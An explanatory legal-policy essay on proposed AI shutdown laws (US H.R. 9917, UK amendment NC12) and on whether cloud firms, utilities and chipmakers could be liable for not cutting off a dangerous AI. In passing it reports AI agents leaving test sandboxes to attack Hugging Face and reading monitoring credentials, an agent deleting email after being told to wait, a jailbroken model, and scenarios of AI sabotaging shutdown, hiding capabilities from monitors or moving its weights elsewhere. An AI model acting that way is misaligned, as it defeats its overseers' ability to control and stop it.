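In June 2026, no American statute clearly allowed officials to order an AI system switched off, so the Commerce Department used an export law to stop Fable 5. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give officials that power and require the largest AI companies to keep a working off switch. A group of British MPs had already proposed a shutdown power aimed at data centres. By early December, neither proposal had become law.

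In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were being used for risky work.

### Which companies the American bill covers

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The bill would apply to a company that operates a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one, offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power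 used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

CISA would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so the thresholds could soon change. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

The revenue condition may contain a loophole. A model released in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so if the bill counts revenue separately for each model, the law would not apply to that model until 2028. By then, the company would probably have replaced it. The wording allows this reading, but the sponsors are very unlikely to have intended it, and a court would more likely add up the revenue from all of a company's covered models.

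Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the interview, reproduced by his office as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he called them a difficult problem because people can change a downloaded model however they like and the company that released it can no longer fix it. The bill does not explicitly exempt these models, but they fall outside it because it applies to companies that provide access to a system. A company that gave away a model's weights and also sold a hosted version might still need an off switch for the hosted one. CISA must consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions, and could use that to extend the law.

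The bill also makes no exception for military systems. Anthropic has told courts that it can't stop the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. If those copies count as Anthropic's technology, H.R. 9917 would require the company to build the remote off switch that the Pentagon feared.

### A duty to have a switch

CISA's rule would require each covered company to be able to do four things:

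- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. Shutting down might include halting further training, or disabling the programs through which a company's own agents act. Anthropic could evidently already end users' access, since it did so on 12 June.

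When CISA writes the rule, it must also consider milder measures for less serious dangers. A company might slow the model's answers, give it less compute, disable one capability, or move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The last of these is close to the safe fallback proposal. CISA must also consider whether a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure.

As written, the bill requires a company to keep an off switch but not to use it until the government orders it to. A company could knowingly let its model empty strangers' bank accounts for a week without breaking this law, if it reported any covered incident to the department within 15 days of learning about it.

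Under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would let a company escape any penalty for an off switch that failed in an emergency if it repaired the switch within a month.

### What counts as an incident

The department could order a shutdown only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

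- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from whatever monitors it or can shut it down
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

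Only the second kind requires that someone be harmed. The bill gives examples of the fourth, such as a system that gains access to its own weights or disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, but the definition isn't limited to them. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting email after she told it to wait. A zealous official could call that a covered incident if the model behind the agent was large enough.

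The definition may leave out both of the events the sponsors gave as reasons for the bill. Ted Lieu's office, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), named the Hugging Face break-in and the order against Anthropic's models, and said the bill addresses the problems they caused. But every kind of covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could fairly argue that the agents left the test when they left their sandboxes, since the bill describes red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, but it should not have to win that argument during an emergency. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that it was responsible, which may explain the poor fit.

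Fable 5 is an even harder case. When researchers got past its filters, the model did what they asked, hid nothing and caused no known damage. A dangerous capability alone is not a covered incident, so officials might have had to rely on export law again.

### The order, the appeal and the penalties

Before giving an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto it. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, tell users, as far as it can, how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks that the company has complied, inspecting the site if necessary, and reports to Congress.

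A company could appeal, but the system would stay off in the meantime unless a judge suspended the order, which the bill does not require. If the department gave an order at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, the company would have until noon on Wednesday to ask it to reconsider. The department would then have five days to reply, or the request would fail automatically. The company would also have until 30 April to take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled against Anthropic in September.

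The bill sets no time limit on an order and no test for lifting one. Commerce kept its controls on Fable for eighteen days, but a department that was unsure what had gone wrong could keep a model off for much longer. The bill gives customers who depend on the model no right to appeal.

The general penalty for breaking the law, for example by never building the off switch, is up to $2 million a day. The penalty for disobeying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day. How much these penalties would affect a company depends on its size.

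| Annual revenue from the technology | Revenue per day | Maximum daily penalty for disobeying an order, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the minimum | About $1.4 million | About 1,460 percent |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100 percent |
| $36.5 billion | $100 million | 20 percent |

A company in the last row would lose less by paying the penalty than by switching everything off. But the department can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that defied a court order could face much heavier sanctions for contempt.

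The introduced text contains no reference to electricity and puts no duty on a company that only runs the building that houses the computers. It includes no compensation for companies or customers that lose a service, no immunity for a company that obeys, and no rule on who should pay the victims of an incident.

A Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean were before Congress in 2026 along with H.R. 9917. In California, an executive order of 18 September led to recommendations on 18 November.

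### The British amendment

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules for protecting the computer systems behind services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. By early June 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed an addition to it, NC12. Eleven other MPs backed the proposal, including two Conservatives. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the campaign group worked with Sobel on it. The group also supports the American bill.

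The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let the government make regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life.

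| | H.R. 9917 | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prepare | Large AI companies | Data centre operators |
| What officials could stop | A covered company's AI system, wholly or partly | A whole data centre, or an AI system in it |
| When they could act | After a covered incident | Once a compromise poses a catastrophic risk |
| Emergency exercises | None required | Regular |
| Report to legislators | No deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate |
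| Before restarting | No conditions | An incident report and measures against a repeat |
| Punishment | Civil penalties | A criminal offence |
| Compensation | None | The High Court may order it |

NC12 deals with several of the practical problems of cutting off a data centre. Operators would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown needs, keep a secure line to the minister, and rehearse shutdowns. If an operator seemed likely to break these rules, officials could close the building or turn off the systems themselves. A switch at the data centre could also work when the developer can't or won't help.

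Its weakness is that the operator of a shared building may not know which machines the AI system is using, and may have to turn off everyone's. The amendment also covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. An unreleased research model like OpenAI's would not be covered, though the minister could perhaps argue that another system in the same building had contributed to the emergency.

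The amendment would let an operator or provider apply to the High Court for compensation only if officials had used their enforcement powers against it. Under this wording, an operator that officials had to force could ask for money, but one that obeyed the minister's first direction could not. Later regulations might correct this. Neither customers nor people harmed by the AI system could apply.

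### Why the government refused

MPs voted down several other additions to the bill in June, including a register of hostile states, which lost by 258 votes to 151 according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The idea of a shutdown power came up again after the bill went to the House of Lords. Kelly (2026) reported on 7 September in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were asking for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

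The British government rejected the idea of a kill switch on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Its reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or someone abroad built another, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

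Yet the government was already asking Parliament for a different way to cut off an AI system. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 4 September, includes a government clause on "vendor-related directions". If a product from a supplier anywhere in the world created a risk to national security, a minister could order an organisation that runs an essential service to stop using it, remove it or disable it. The clause does not mention AI, but a minister could presumably use it to make a British water company disconnect an American AI agent. This would protect the company even if the model kept running in Virginia, but it would not stop a model from attacking the company from outside.

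In October the government went further, but it still did not propose a general off switch. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) said the government was considering how the bill could reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems, for example by having companies report near misses. It was also planning how to respond when agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

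A government amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing a repeat, with detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), a critic, described a much broader measure in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and punish those that refused. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could come under the law as a critical supplier. Smith worried that companies would release their models later in Britain, or not at all, and cited research that this had already happened with 7 percent of releases.

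Powers to inspect and test might prevent some emergencies, but they do not stop a system already doing harm. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November and that the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December. The bill would require data centre operators, among others, to report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it and to give more detail within 72 hours. H.R. 9917 allows 15 days, which is a long time if other companies are running the same model.

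### Objections to a compulsory off switch

A compulsory off switch could become a target. Someone with a stolen password or a convincing forged order could cut off every hospital and bank that relied on the model. An AI system might also try to find the switch and disable it. This is plausible because OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

Much of this danger exists already, because any company that hosts a model can stop hosting it. Under H.R. 9917, officials must send an order to the company, whose staff can ring back to check that it is genuine. NC12 carries more risk because it could put new shutdown equipment in many data centres, some with small security teams. Manual breakers would reduce that risk, though they are slower to use. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would help in either country.

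The complaint about vague triggers seems to justify changing the American text. An official could stretch "loss-of-control scenario" to cover an ordinary software error, and Judge Lin's finding that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them shows why a company might fear that. Under H.R. 9917, the secretary must consult two officials, but both serve the same president, and the company's first appeal goes back to the secretary.

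Supporters can answer that nobody can list everything a new kind of system might do wrong in advance, and that an order must be proportionate. Requiring serious harm would make it clearer when officials could act, but they would then have to wait until ten people were dead. NC12 is a reasonable compromise because it lets a minister act on a risk but defines how grave the risk must be. An order would also be easier to defend if it expired after a week or two unless a judge renewed it.

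Some people who take the danger of AI seriously agree with the British government's objection that one country's off switch would have little reach. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he understood the decision to reject the switch. He thought a national off switch would be largely ineffective without cooperation from AI providers and the operators of the infrastructure they use, according to *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a report in the Slovenian magazine Monitor. Others thought Britain's dependence on foreign technology was the larger problem. Hale (2026) has a blunter version of this view as its title, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* created in the United States.

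The objection is much weaker against the American bill. When Anthropic obeyed the June order, Fable stopped working everywhere, because the company controlled the service worldwide. But an American law would not reach a Chinese model, or any model that people had already downloaded. Britain could still switch off a system running on British soil, and a government can act fastest against local machines. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Countries that agreed on that principle would still need national laws to carry it out.

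Lieu also expects critics to say his bill would slow the industry down. He compares the bill to crash testing for cars and says it leaves companies free to build their models as they like. One supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will release them sooner and win more customers. That may be true of customers such as hospitals, but a law would be less necessary if the market reliably rewarded a good off switch.

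### Breaking the law as evidence of negligence

H.R. 9917 has no provision allowing victims to sue a company for violating it, and American courts seldom infer such a right when a federal statute does not include one. But a victim who sues for negligence under state law could still use the violation to show that the company was careless.

In most American states, breaking a safety law without an excuse counts as negligence in itself (negligence per se) if the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. Other states treat the violation only as evidence for the jury to weigh. California presumes that the defendant was negligent, but the defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

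Suppose the bill has passed, and a water company uses an agent to control the chlorine at a treatment works. At 2:00 the agent starts adding far too much and locks the engineers out. At 2:10 the water company asks the developer of the underlying model to suspend its account. The developer never built a way to suspend a single account, although CISA's rule required one, and takes until 4:00 to block the agent. With the required switch, it would have blocked the agent by 2:20. Fifty people fall ill, ten from water that left the works before 2:20 and forty from water that left later.

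The forty have a good claim against the developer because the missing switch violated a law meant to let companies stop dangerous systems, and a working switch would have kept the bad water from reaching these people. The other ten would have fallen ill anyway, so they would need to show some other carelessness, perhaps in how the water company set up the agent.

Courts have long required a link between the breach of a safety law and the harm. In *Martin v. Herzog*, a New York case of 1920, a man driving his buggy at night without the lights required by law died in a collision with a car. The court held that leaving off the lights was negligence in itself, but that it would matter only if it had contributed to the accident. The harm must also be of the kind the law was meant to prevent. In the English case of *Gorris v. Scott* in 1874, a shipowner had ignored a rule that animals on deck must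 be kept in pens, and a storm washed some sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the rule was intended to stop disease from spreading, so their owner could not rely on it. A court might likewise decide that H.R. 9917 exists to prevent disasters, and refuse to let a shopkeeper rely on it in a claim over a few hundred wrong orders.

If, however, the developer had a working switch and chose not to use it, it would have complied with H.R. 9917, because the bill requires only the ability to switch the system off. The forty would then have to rely on the ordinary rules about omissions. They could argue that the developer was supplying the agent's decisions minute by minute, had received a warning, and could easily have stopped. A law requiring every large developer to keep a switch would help them indirectly, since the developer could no longer say that it had no way to intervene.

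The allowance for technical defects could help a defendant too. If the switch existed but broke, and the developer repaired it within 30 days, claimants would have no violation to cite. They could still ask why nobody had tested the switch. Complying with the law also wouldn't prove that a company had been careful, because courts usually treat a safety law as a minimum. CISA's voluntary standards might set a higher minimum in practice, even for companies too small for the law to cover.

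English courts would start by asking whether Parliament meant to let individuals sue. In *Groves v. Lord Wimborne* (1898), a boy working at an ironworks caught his arm in machinery that the owner was legally required to fence. The court let him claim damages, although the statute already provided for a fine. But that law protected a specific group, factory workers, whereas NC12 is meant to protect the whole country and carries its own criminal penalty. Judges often take these two features as signs that Parliament did not intend private claims. Skipping its emergency exercises would still count against a data centre operator in an ordinary negligence case.

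### Whether obeying an order protects a company

H.R. 9917 would allow a shutdown order only after an incident, and the victims' losses may already have occurred by then. Obeying the order would therefore do little to help a company accused of causing the incident.

A court is unlikely to find a company careless for obeying a valid shutdown order, even if the shutdown itself causes harm. If a hospital loses its AI system and a patient suffers, the company can argue that the law left it no choice. It could make a similar argument against customers who sue for breach of contract, since the law generally excuses a party from doing what the government has forbidden, and many contracts include the same exception.

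But that protection covers only what the order required. If the department told a company to suspend one account and it shut off a whole region because that was easier, the other customers could argue that the order didn't excuse the wider shutdown. The bill also requires the company to notify users as far as it can. A hospital that heard nothing for six hours, when an email would have taken a minute, could point to that failure, as the people who drank the chlorinated water could.

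An order can also require too little. Suppose the department tells a company to slow a model down, but the company's engineers can see that the model is still breaking into power stations. The order sets only the minimum the company must do, so a court could still find that a careful company would have switched the model off.

Congress has given more protection in other emergencies. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a power plant that must break an environmental rule to comply with an emergency order is not liable for the breach. A similar clause in H.R. 9917 could protect a company from claims over the shutdown while leaving it liable for the incident. Without one, a company that doubts whether an order is valid has to choose quickly between penalties of up to $20 million a day and lawsuits from its customers.

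## Cloud companies, chipmakers and utilities that could disconnect a customer

H.R. 9917 would put no duty on a company that merely rents out computers, sells electricity or makes chips. Any of them might still be able to stop a customer's AI system, and victims may want to sue one that didn't, particularly if the customer is bankrupt, abroad or impossible to identify. The closest American precedents concern music piracy and terrorism, and in both areas the Supreme Court ruled for companies accused of continuing to serve lawbreakers.

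### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, a firm whose software detects illegal music sharing and traces it to an internet connection. Over roughly two years MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices about its subscribers.

According to Cox's account in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), the company sent a warning after the second piracy notice about a subscriber. Further notices led to temporary suspensions, and after thirteen the subscriber could lose service. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for piracy, while terminating hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills in the same period. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the piracy it was told about. Both sides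 therefore accepted that Cox could disconnect subscribers, but disagreed about how often it should have done so for piracy.

A jury found Cox liable in 2019 and awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, according to Stohr in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. The jury accepted claims of contributory liability, for helping other people infringe copyright, and vicarious liability, which in copyright law means profiting from infringement that one could have supervised. An appeals court upheld only the contributory claim and threw out the damages. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the contributory claim too.

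Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a service provider contributes to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. In *Grokster* (2005), for example, two software companies had encouraged infringement by promoting their file-sharing programs as tools for piracy. The lawful-use test had protected Sony itself in 1984, when film studios sued over its Betamax video recorder, because people could also use the machine to record television programmes and watch them later. Cox had not encouraged piracy, and internet access has many lawful uses, so Cox was not liable for contributory infringement merely because it knew that particular accounts were infringing and failed to close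 them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law without good reason. She would have left open the possibility of liability for aiding and abetting, which means intentionally helping someone else do wrong. Courts can sometimes infer that intention from what the helper knew. For example, a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone, may be liable even without wanting anyone shot.

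In her view, Cox did not know enough for that. Each notice identified only a connection, which anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password might have used to infringe. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet providers with thousands of users. But she warned that under the majority's rule, a provider would not be liable for selling a connection to a man who said his last provider had cut him off for piracy.

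Lawyers also read the ruling broadly. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) writes that the majority seems to have rejected the older test, under which knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it was enough for liability. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks the decision may rule out aiding and abetting claims in copyright cases.

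### Twitter v. Taamneh

The Court had already dealt with a similar argument in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). On 1 January 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State group killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to an attack. They said the companies knew the group was using their sites to recruit and raise money, yet recommended its posts to users and did too little to remove its accounts.

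All nine justices ruled for the companies. To aid and abet a wrong, someone must consciously and culpably take part in it so as to help it succeed. The companies had given the group's supporters no special treatment, and the link between their websites and the shooting was remote. The Court added that the relatives had identified no duty requiring communications companies to cut off customers after discovering illegal use, but it left open whether one might exist in other circumstances.

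In 2025 the Court threw out Mexico's claim against American gun manufacturers. The manufacturers knew that some dealers were supplying drug cartels, but Mexico couldn't show that they knew which ones. A cloud company is in much the same position if it knows only that some of its thousands of customers must be running dangerous agents. But a cloud company that has received a hospital's logs of an attack from a particular rented server knows far more than Cox or the gun manufacturers did.

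### How much of this applies to negligence

Both *Cox* and *Taamneh* concern when one party is liable for another's wrong under a federal statute, which is why intention matters so much in them. Neither decides a negligence claim, in which the claimant alleges that the supplier itself was careless. Carelessness requires no intention. Negligence is also mostly state law, on which state courts have the final word.

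Aiding and abetting may not apply when an AI system has escaped, because the supplier must have helped a wrongdoer. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and no human meant it to, the supplier may not have helped anyone commit a wrong. The hospital would then have to rely on a negligence claim.

State judges may still borrow from *Taamneh*, since the Court drew much of its reasoning from the common law. The ordinary rule on omissions also favours suppliers, who generally have no duty to protect strangers from a customer. Courts worry that a supplier could otherwise be liable to too many people. During New York's 1977 blackout, Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on the dark stairs of his building. The electricity company had been grossly negligent, but in 1985 the state's highest court rejected his claim against it. The landlord was the company's customer for the stairs' electricity,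 and the court reasoned that liability to everyone in the city might be crushing.

A claimant's best argument is probably negligent entrustment, a rule that can make people liable for supplying something to a person they know is likely to misuse it. In 1997 Florida's Supreme Court applied it to a shop that had sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend.

That case concerned a single sale, and a supplier could reply that it rented out its computers before it had any reason for suspicion. But a company that rents chips by the hour supplies more computing every hour. If it continues after a specific warning, a court could reasonably treat each new hour as an act of supply rather than a failure to rescue. The argument is untested, and a judge who saw the rental as one continuing arrangement might reject it.

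### Two rules about the power to stop

Vicarious liability in American copyright law requires that the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. The defendant need not have intended the infringement or known about it. In a leading case from 1963, a department store chain let another business run the record counters in its shops. The chain had the final say over the counters' staff and took 10 or 12 percent of the sales. When the business sold pirated records, the chain was liable, although it had not known about them.

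Sony lost its vicarious liability claim because the appeals court found that Cox did not profit directly from piracy, as the claim required. Subscribers paid for internet access whether they used it lawfully or not. According to SCOTUSblog's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Inc*, Sony asked the Supreme Court whether it was enough for a company to expect to profit from the business in which the infringement took place. The Court declined to hear that question in June 2025, so its 2026 ruling left the vicarious liability rule unchanged.

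Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the liability of a hosting company, which stores information for its customers, depends more on what it knows. The company is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but it loses this protection if it learns of the material and does not promptly remove it or block access to it. A victim can give the company that knowledge by sending a notice clear enough for a careful company to recognise the illegality without detailed legal research. If the victim is claiming damages, it is also enough that the company knew of facts that made the illegality obvious. The Act does not let governments require hosts to monitor everything their customers store.

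A host that loses the protection can no longer use the Act to block a claim, but the victim still needs grounds for one under national law, such as negligence. Internet providers like Cox that only carry traffic have stronger protection than hosts. They keep it even after a warning, although a court can order them to end an infringement. A European claim for damages on the facts of *Cox* would therefore probably have failed too.

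### Cloud companies

A cloud company rents out servers and storage over the internet. It knows which account uses which machines and can suspend one account without affecting the others, as Microsoft did to part of the Israeli military in September 2025.

On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" specific storage and AI services to the unit. Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel.

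Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from looking at what the unit had stored, so its reviewers examined the company's own accounts, documents and messages. They found evidence for parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including information about the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

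Microsoft cut the unit off about seven weeks after the *Guardian*'s report, but the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of it, according to later *Guardian* reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. An AI agent with a copy of its own weights and an account at another cloud company could presumably move just as quickly.

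Microsoft has since tightened its checks on customers that are security agencies and given staff new ways to report concerns, according to Adelson's Hebrew article *After the storm around the IDF and 8200* (2026). Campaigners still object to what it supplies, and Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced a second warning to the company on 7 December, arguing that its contracts probably contribute to violations of international law. Like MarkMonitor's notices, such warnings make it harder for a company to say later that it didn't know.

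Suppose a customer's agent on rented servers is breaking into hospitals, and one hospital sends the cloud company the addresses of the attacking machines. The company can match them to a single account, whereas Cox could not match an address to a single person. Even so, the account's owner may not be to blame. OpenAI's agents used a program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal when they attacked Hugging Face, so suspending that customer would have punished another victim, though it might also have interrupted the attack. A short suspension while staff call the customer seems a reasonable compromise, as long as nothing vital runs on the account.

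Copyright's vicarious liability rule fits cloud companies better than it fitted Cox. Their contracts give them the right to suspend customers, and many charge by the hour or by the chip, so an agent that does more harm may also earn them more. If the agent were selling pirated films from rented servers, the film companies could use the rule directly, although the cloud company would answer that it charges the same for lawful work. The hospitals could not use the rule, because it covers only copyright. Outside copyright, vicarious liability normally requires a relationship such as employment, and a customer does not work for its cloud company.

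Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a cloud company that received clear evidence of stolen patient records on its servers would have to remove them promptly or lose its protection from liability as a host. Liability for the attack itself is less clear. The Act refers to illegal activity as well as illegal content, but it protects hosts from liability for the information they store. A claim that the company carelessly supplied the computing power for a break-in may fall outside that protection from the start, in which case national negligence law would decide it.

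### Electricity companies

An electricity company cannot see what a customer's computers are doing, and it has less freedom than a cloud company to refuse service. English common law required innkeepers and carriers to accept any traveller who could pay. American states apply a similar duty to utilities, partly because utility customers usually have no other supplier.

The customer often has a right to a warning as well. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility had to tell customers how they could dispute a bill before it cut them off. State rules generally require private utilities to give notice too. These requirements are designed to protect families from losing their heating over a billing mistake, but they would also give an AI system several days to prepare for a shutoff.

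It would therefore be difficult to blame a utility for leaving a data centre connected. The victim would have to show that the utility knew what was happening, that its terms allowed disconnection, and that cutting the power would have worked despite the site's generators. Neither of the rules about a power to stop would help the victim much. A utility sells more electricity when an agent uses more, but it has no practical way to supervise the agent. The Digital Services Act does not apply because a power line neither stores nor carries a customer's information.

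Utilities can be liable for not cutting the power when their own equipment is the danger. In 2023 an Oregon jury found that PacifiCorp had been grossly negligent in keeping its lines live during a windstorm in September 2020, when fires burned hundreds of homes. PacifiCorp appealed. The company owned the lines and had been warned about the weather, so it resembled the lorry driver whose load has fallen into the road. A utility that safely supplies a data centre running harmful software is in a different position, because its equipment is not the source of the danger.

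A law could make utilities responsible without asking them to judge what an AI system is doing. Since 1961, American law has required a telephone company to disconnect a line, after reasonable notice to the subscriber, when a law enforcement agency tells the company in writing that the line is carrying illegal gambling information. The subscriber can challenge the decision in court, and the company is not liable for damages for complying. A similar rule for data centres would need a much shorter notice period. But it would give the decision to officials who might know what the AI system was doing, and a utility that ignored their notice could not claim it had no duty to act.

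### Chipmakers

A company normally cannot stop a buyer from using a chip it has sold. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposes changing this for the specialised chips in data centres. Each chip would need an "operating license", a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A security module on the chip would check the key and block the chip if the key had expired.

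Many chips already have some of the necessary features. iPhones use similar ones to stop people from installing unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check that chips in its data centres have not been tampered with. These features do not usually have to withstand a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough. Updates to the chips' built-in software could deliver early versions sooner, and the next step would be chips on which an inspector could see signs of tampering.

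How quickly a licence could stop an AI system depends on how long each key lasts. If keys last 30 days, and a regulator decides on a random day not to renew one, the chip will keep running for 15 days on average and may run for almost 30. One-day keys would stop it within 24 hours, but if the renewal service then broke down for a day, every licensed chip would stop, including those running hospital systems. The regulator would also need to know which chips the dangerous system was using, just as an electricity company would need to know which building to disconnect.

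Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected built-in off switches in August 2025. In a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a control able to disable many chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. He also cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

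Nvidia is right about the danger of a single point of failure. Somebody who stole the licence-signing key could keep forbidden chips running, and somebody who disabled the renewal service could stop lawful ones. Other parts of its objection don't fit the CNAS proposal. Nvidia objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge, but buyers would know about an operating licence. It also lists medical scanners and air traffic radar among the machines that use its chips, but CNAS would apply licences mainly to chips in data centres. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may avoid chips that Americans can turn off. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* noted that Chinese officials were already alleging that such switches existed.

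The post appeared while Congress was considering the Chip Security Act. As introduced in May 2025, the bill required technology to track chips and left open the possibility of remote off switches later. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence policy bill included the Chip Security Act, and that Congress was on course to pass the package within days. Another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

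The current Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). That would show officials where a chip was, but would not let anyone turn it off. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but this may be overstated. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

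Nvidia is learning much more about who uses its chips. On 30 November it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips to run its Fleet Intelligence software, to combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it also asks such companies for lists of their customers before allocating chips. A victim could one day use these records to argue that Nvidia knew who was running a dangerous system. But without a switch, Nvidia could do little except stop selling to that customer or warn the authorities.

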